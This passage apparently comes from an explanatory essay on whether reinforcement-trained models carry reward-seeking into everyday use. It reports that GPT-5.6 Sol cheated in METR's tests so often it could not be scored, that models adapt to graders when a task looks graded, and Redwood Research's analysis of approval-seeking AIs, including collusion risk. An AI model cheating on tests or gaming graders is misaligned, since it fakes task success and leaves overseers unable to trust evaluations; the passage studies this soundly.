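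nostalgebraist doubts that models carry the pursuit of reward into everything they do. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in tests by METR, an independent evaluator, that METR could not give it a meaningful score. Yet nostalgebraist uses the model almost daily for programming and reports no cheating. The faults that do appear, such as irritating turns of phrase, persist even after the model accepts that the user dislikes them, which suggests reflexes. Reinforcement learning has meanwhile made the model better at open-ended software design, so its skills seem to have spread further than its cheating.

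A researcher on the o3 study replied that this gives too much weight to personal experience, and that people regularly see models cheat in ordinary coding. nostalgebraist accepts that models adapt to graders when a task looks graded. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how often real work looks that way. A long autonomous task with a measurable result resembles training much more than a design conversation does.

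Even a model that does pursue approval may be less dangerous than one with ambitions of its own. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that people could often satisfy such a model with few resources, that it might care only about its current task and so have less reason to collude, and that developers would probably notice the problem at first. It also predicts that much of the risk will come from models that are only partly like this and otherwise benign.
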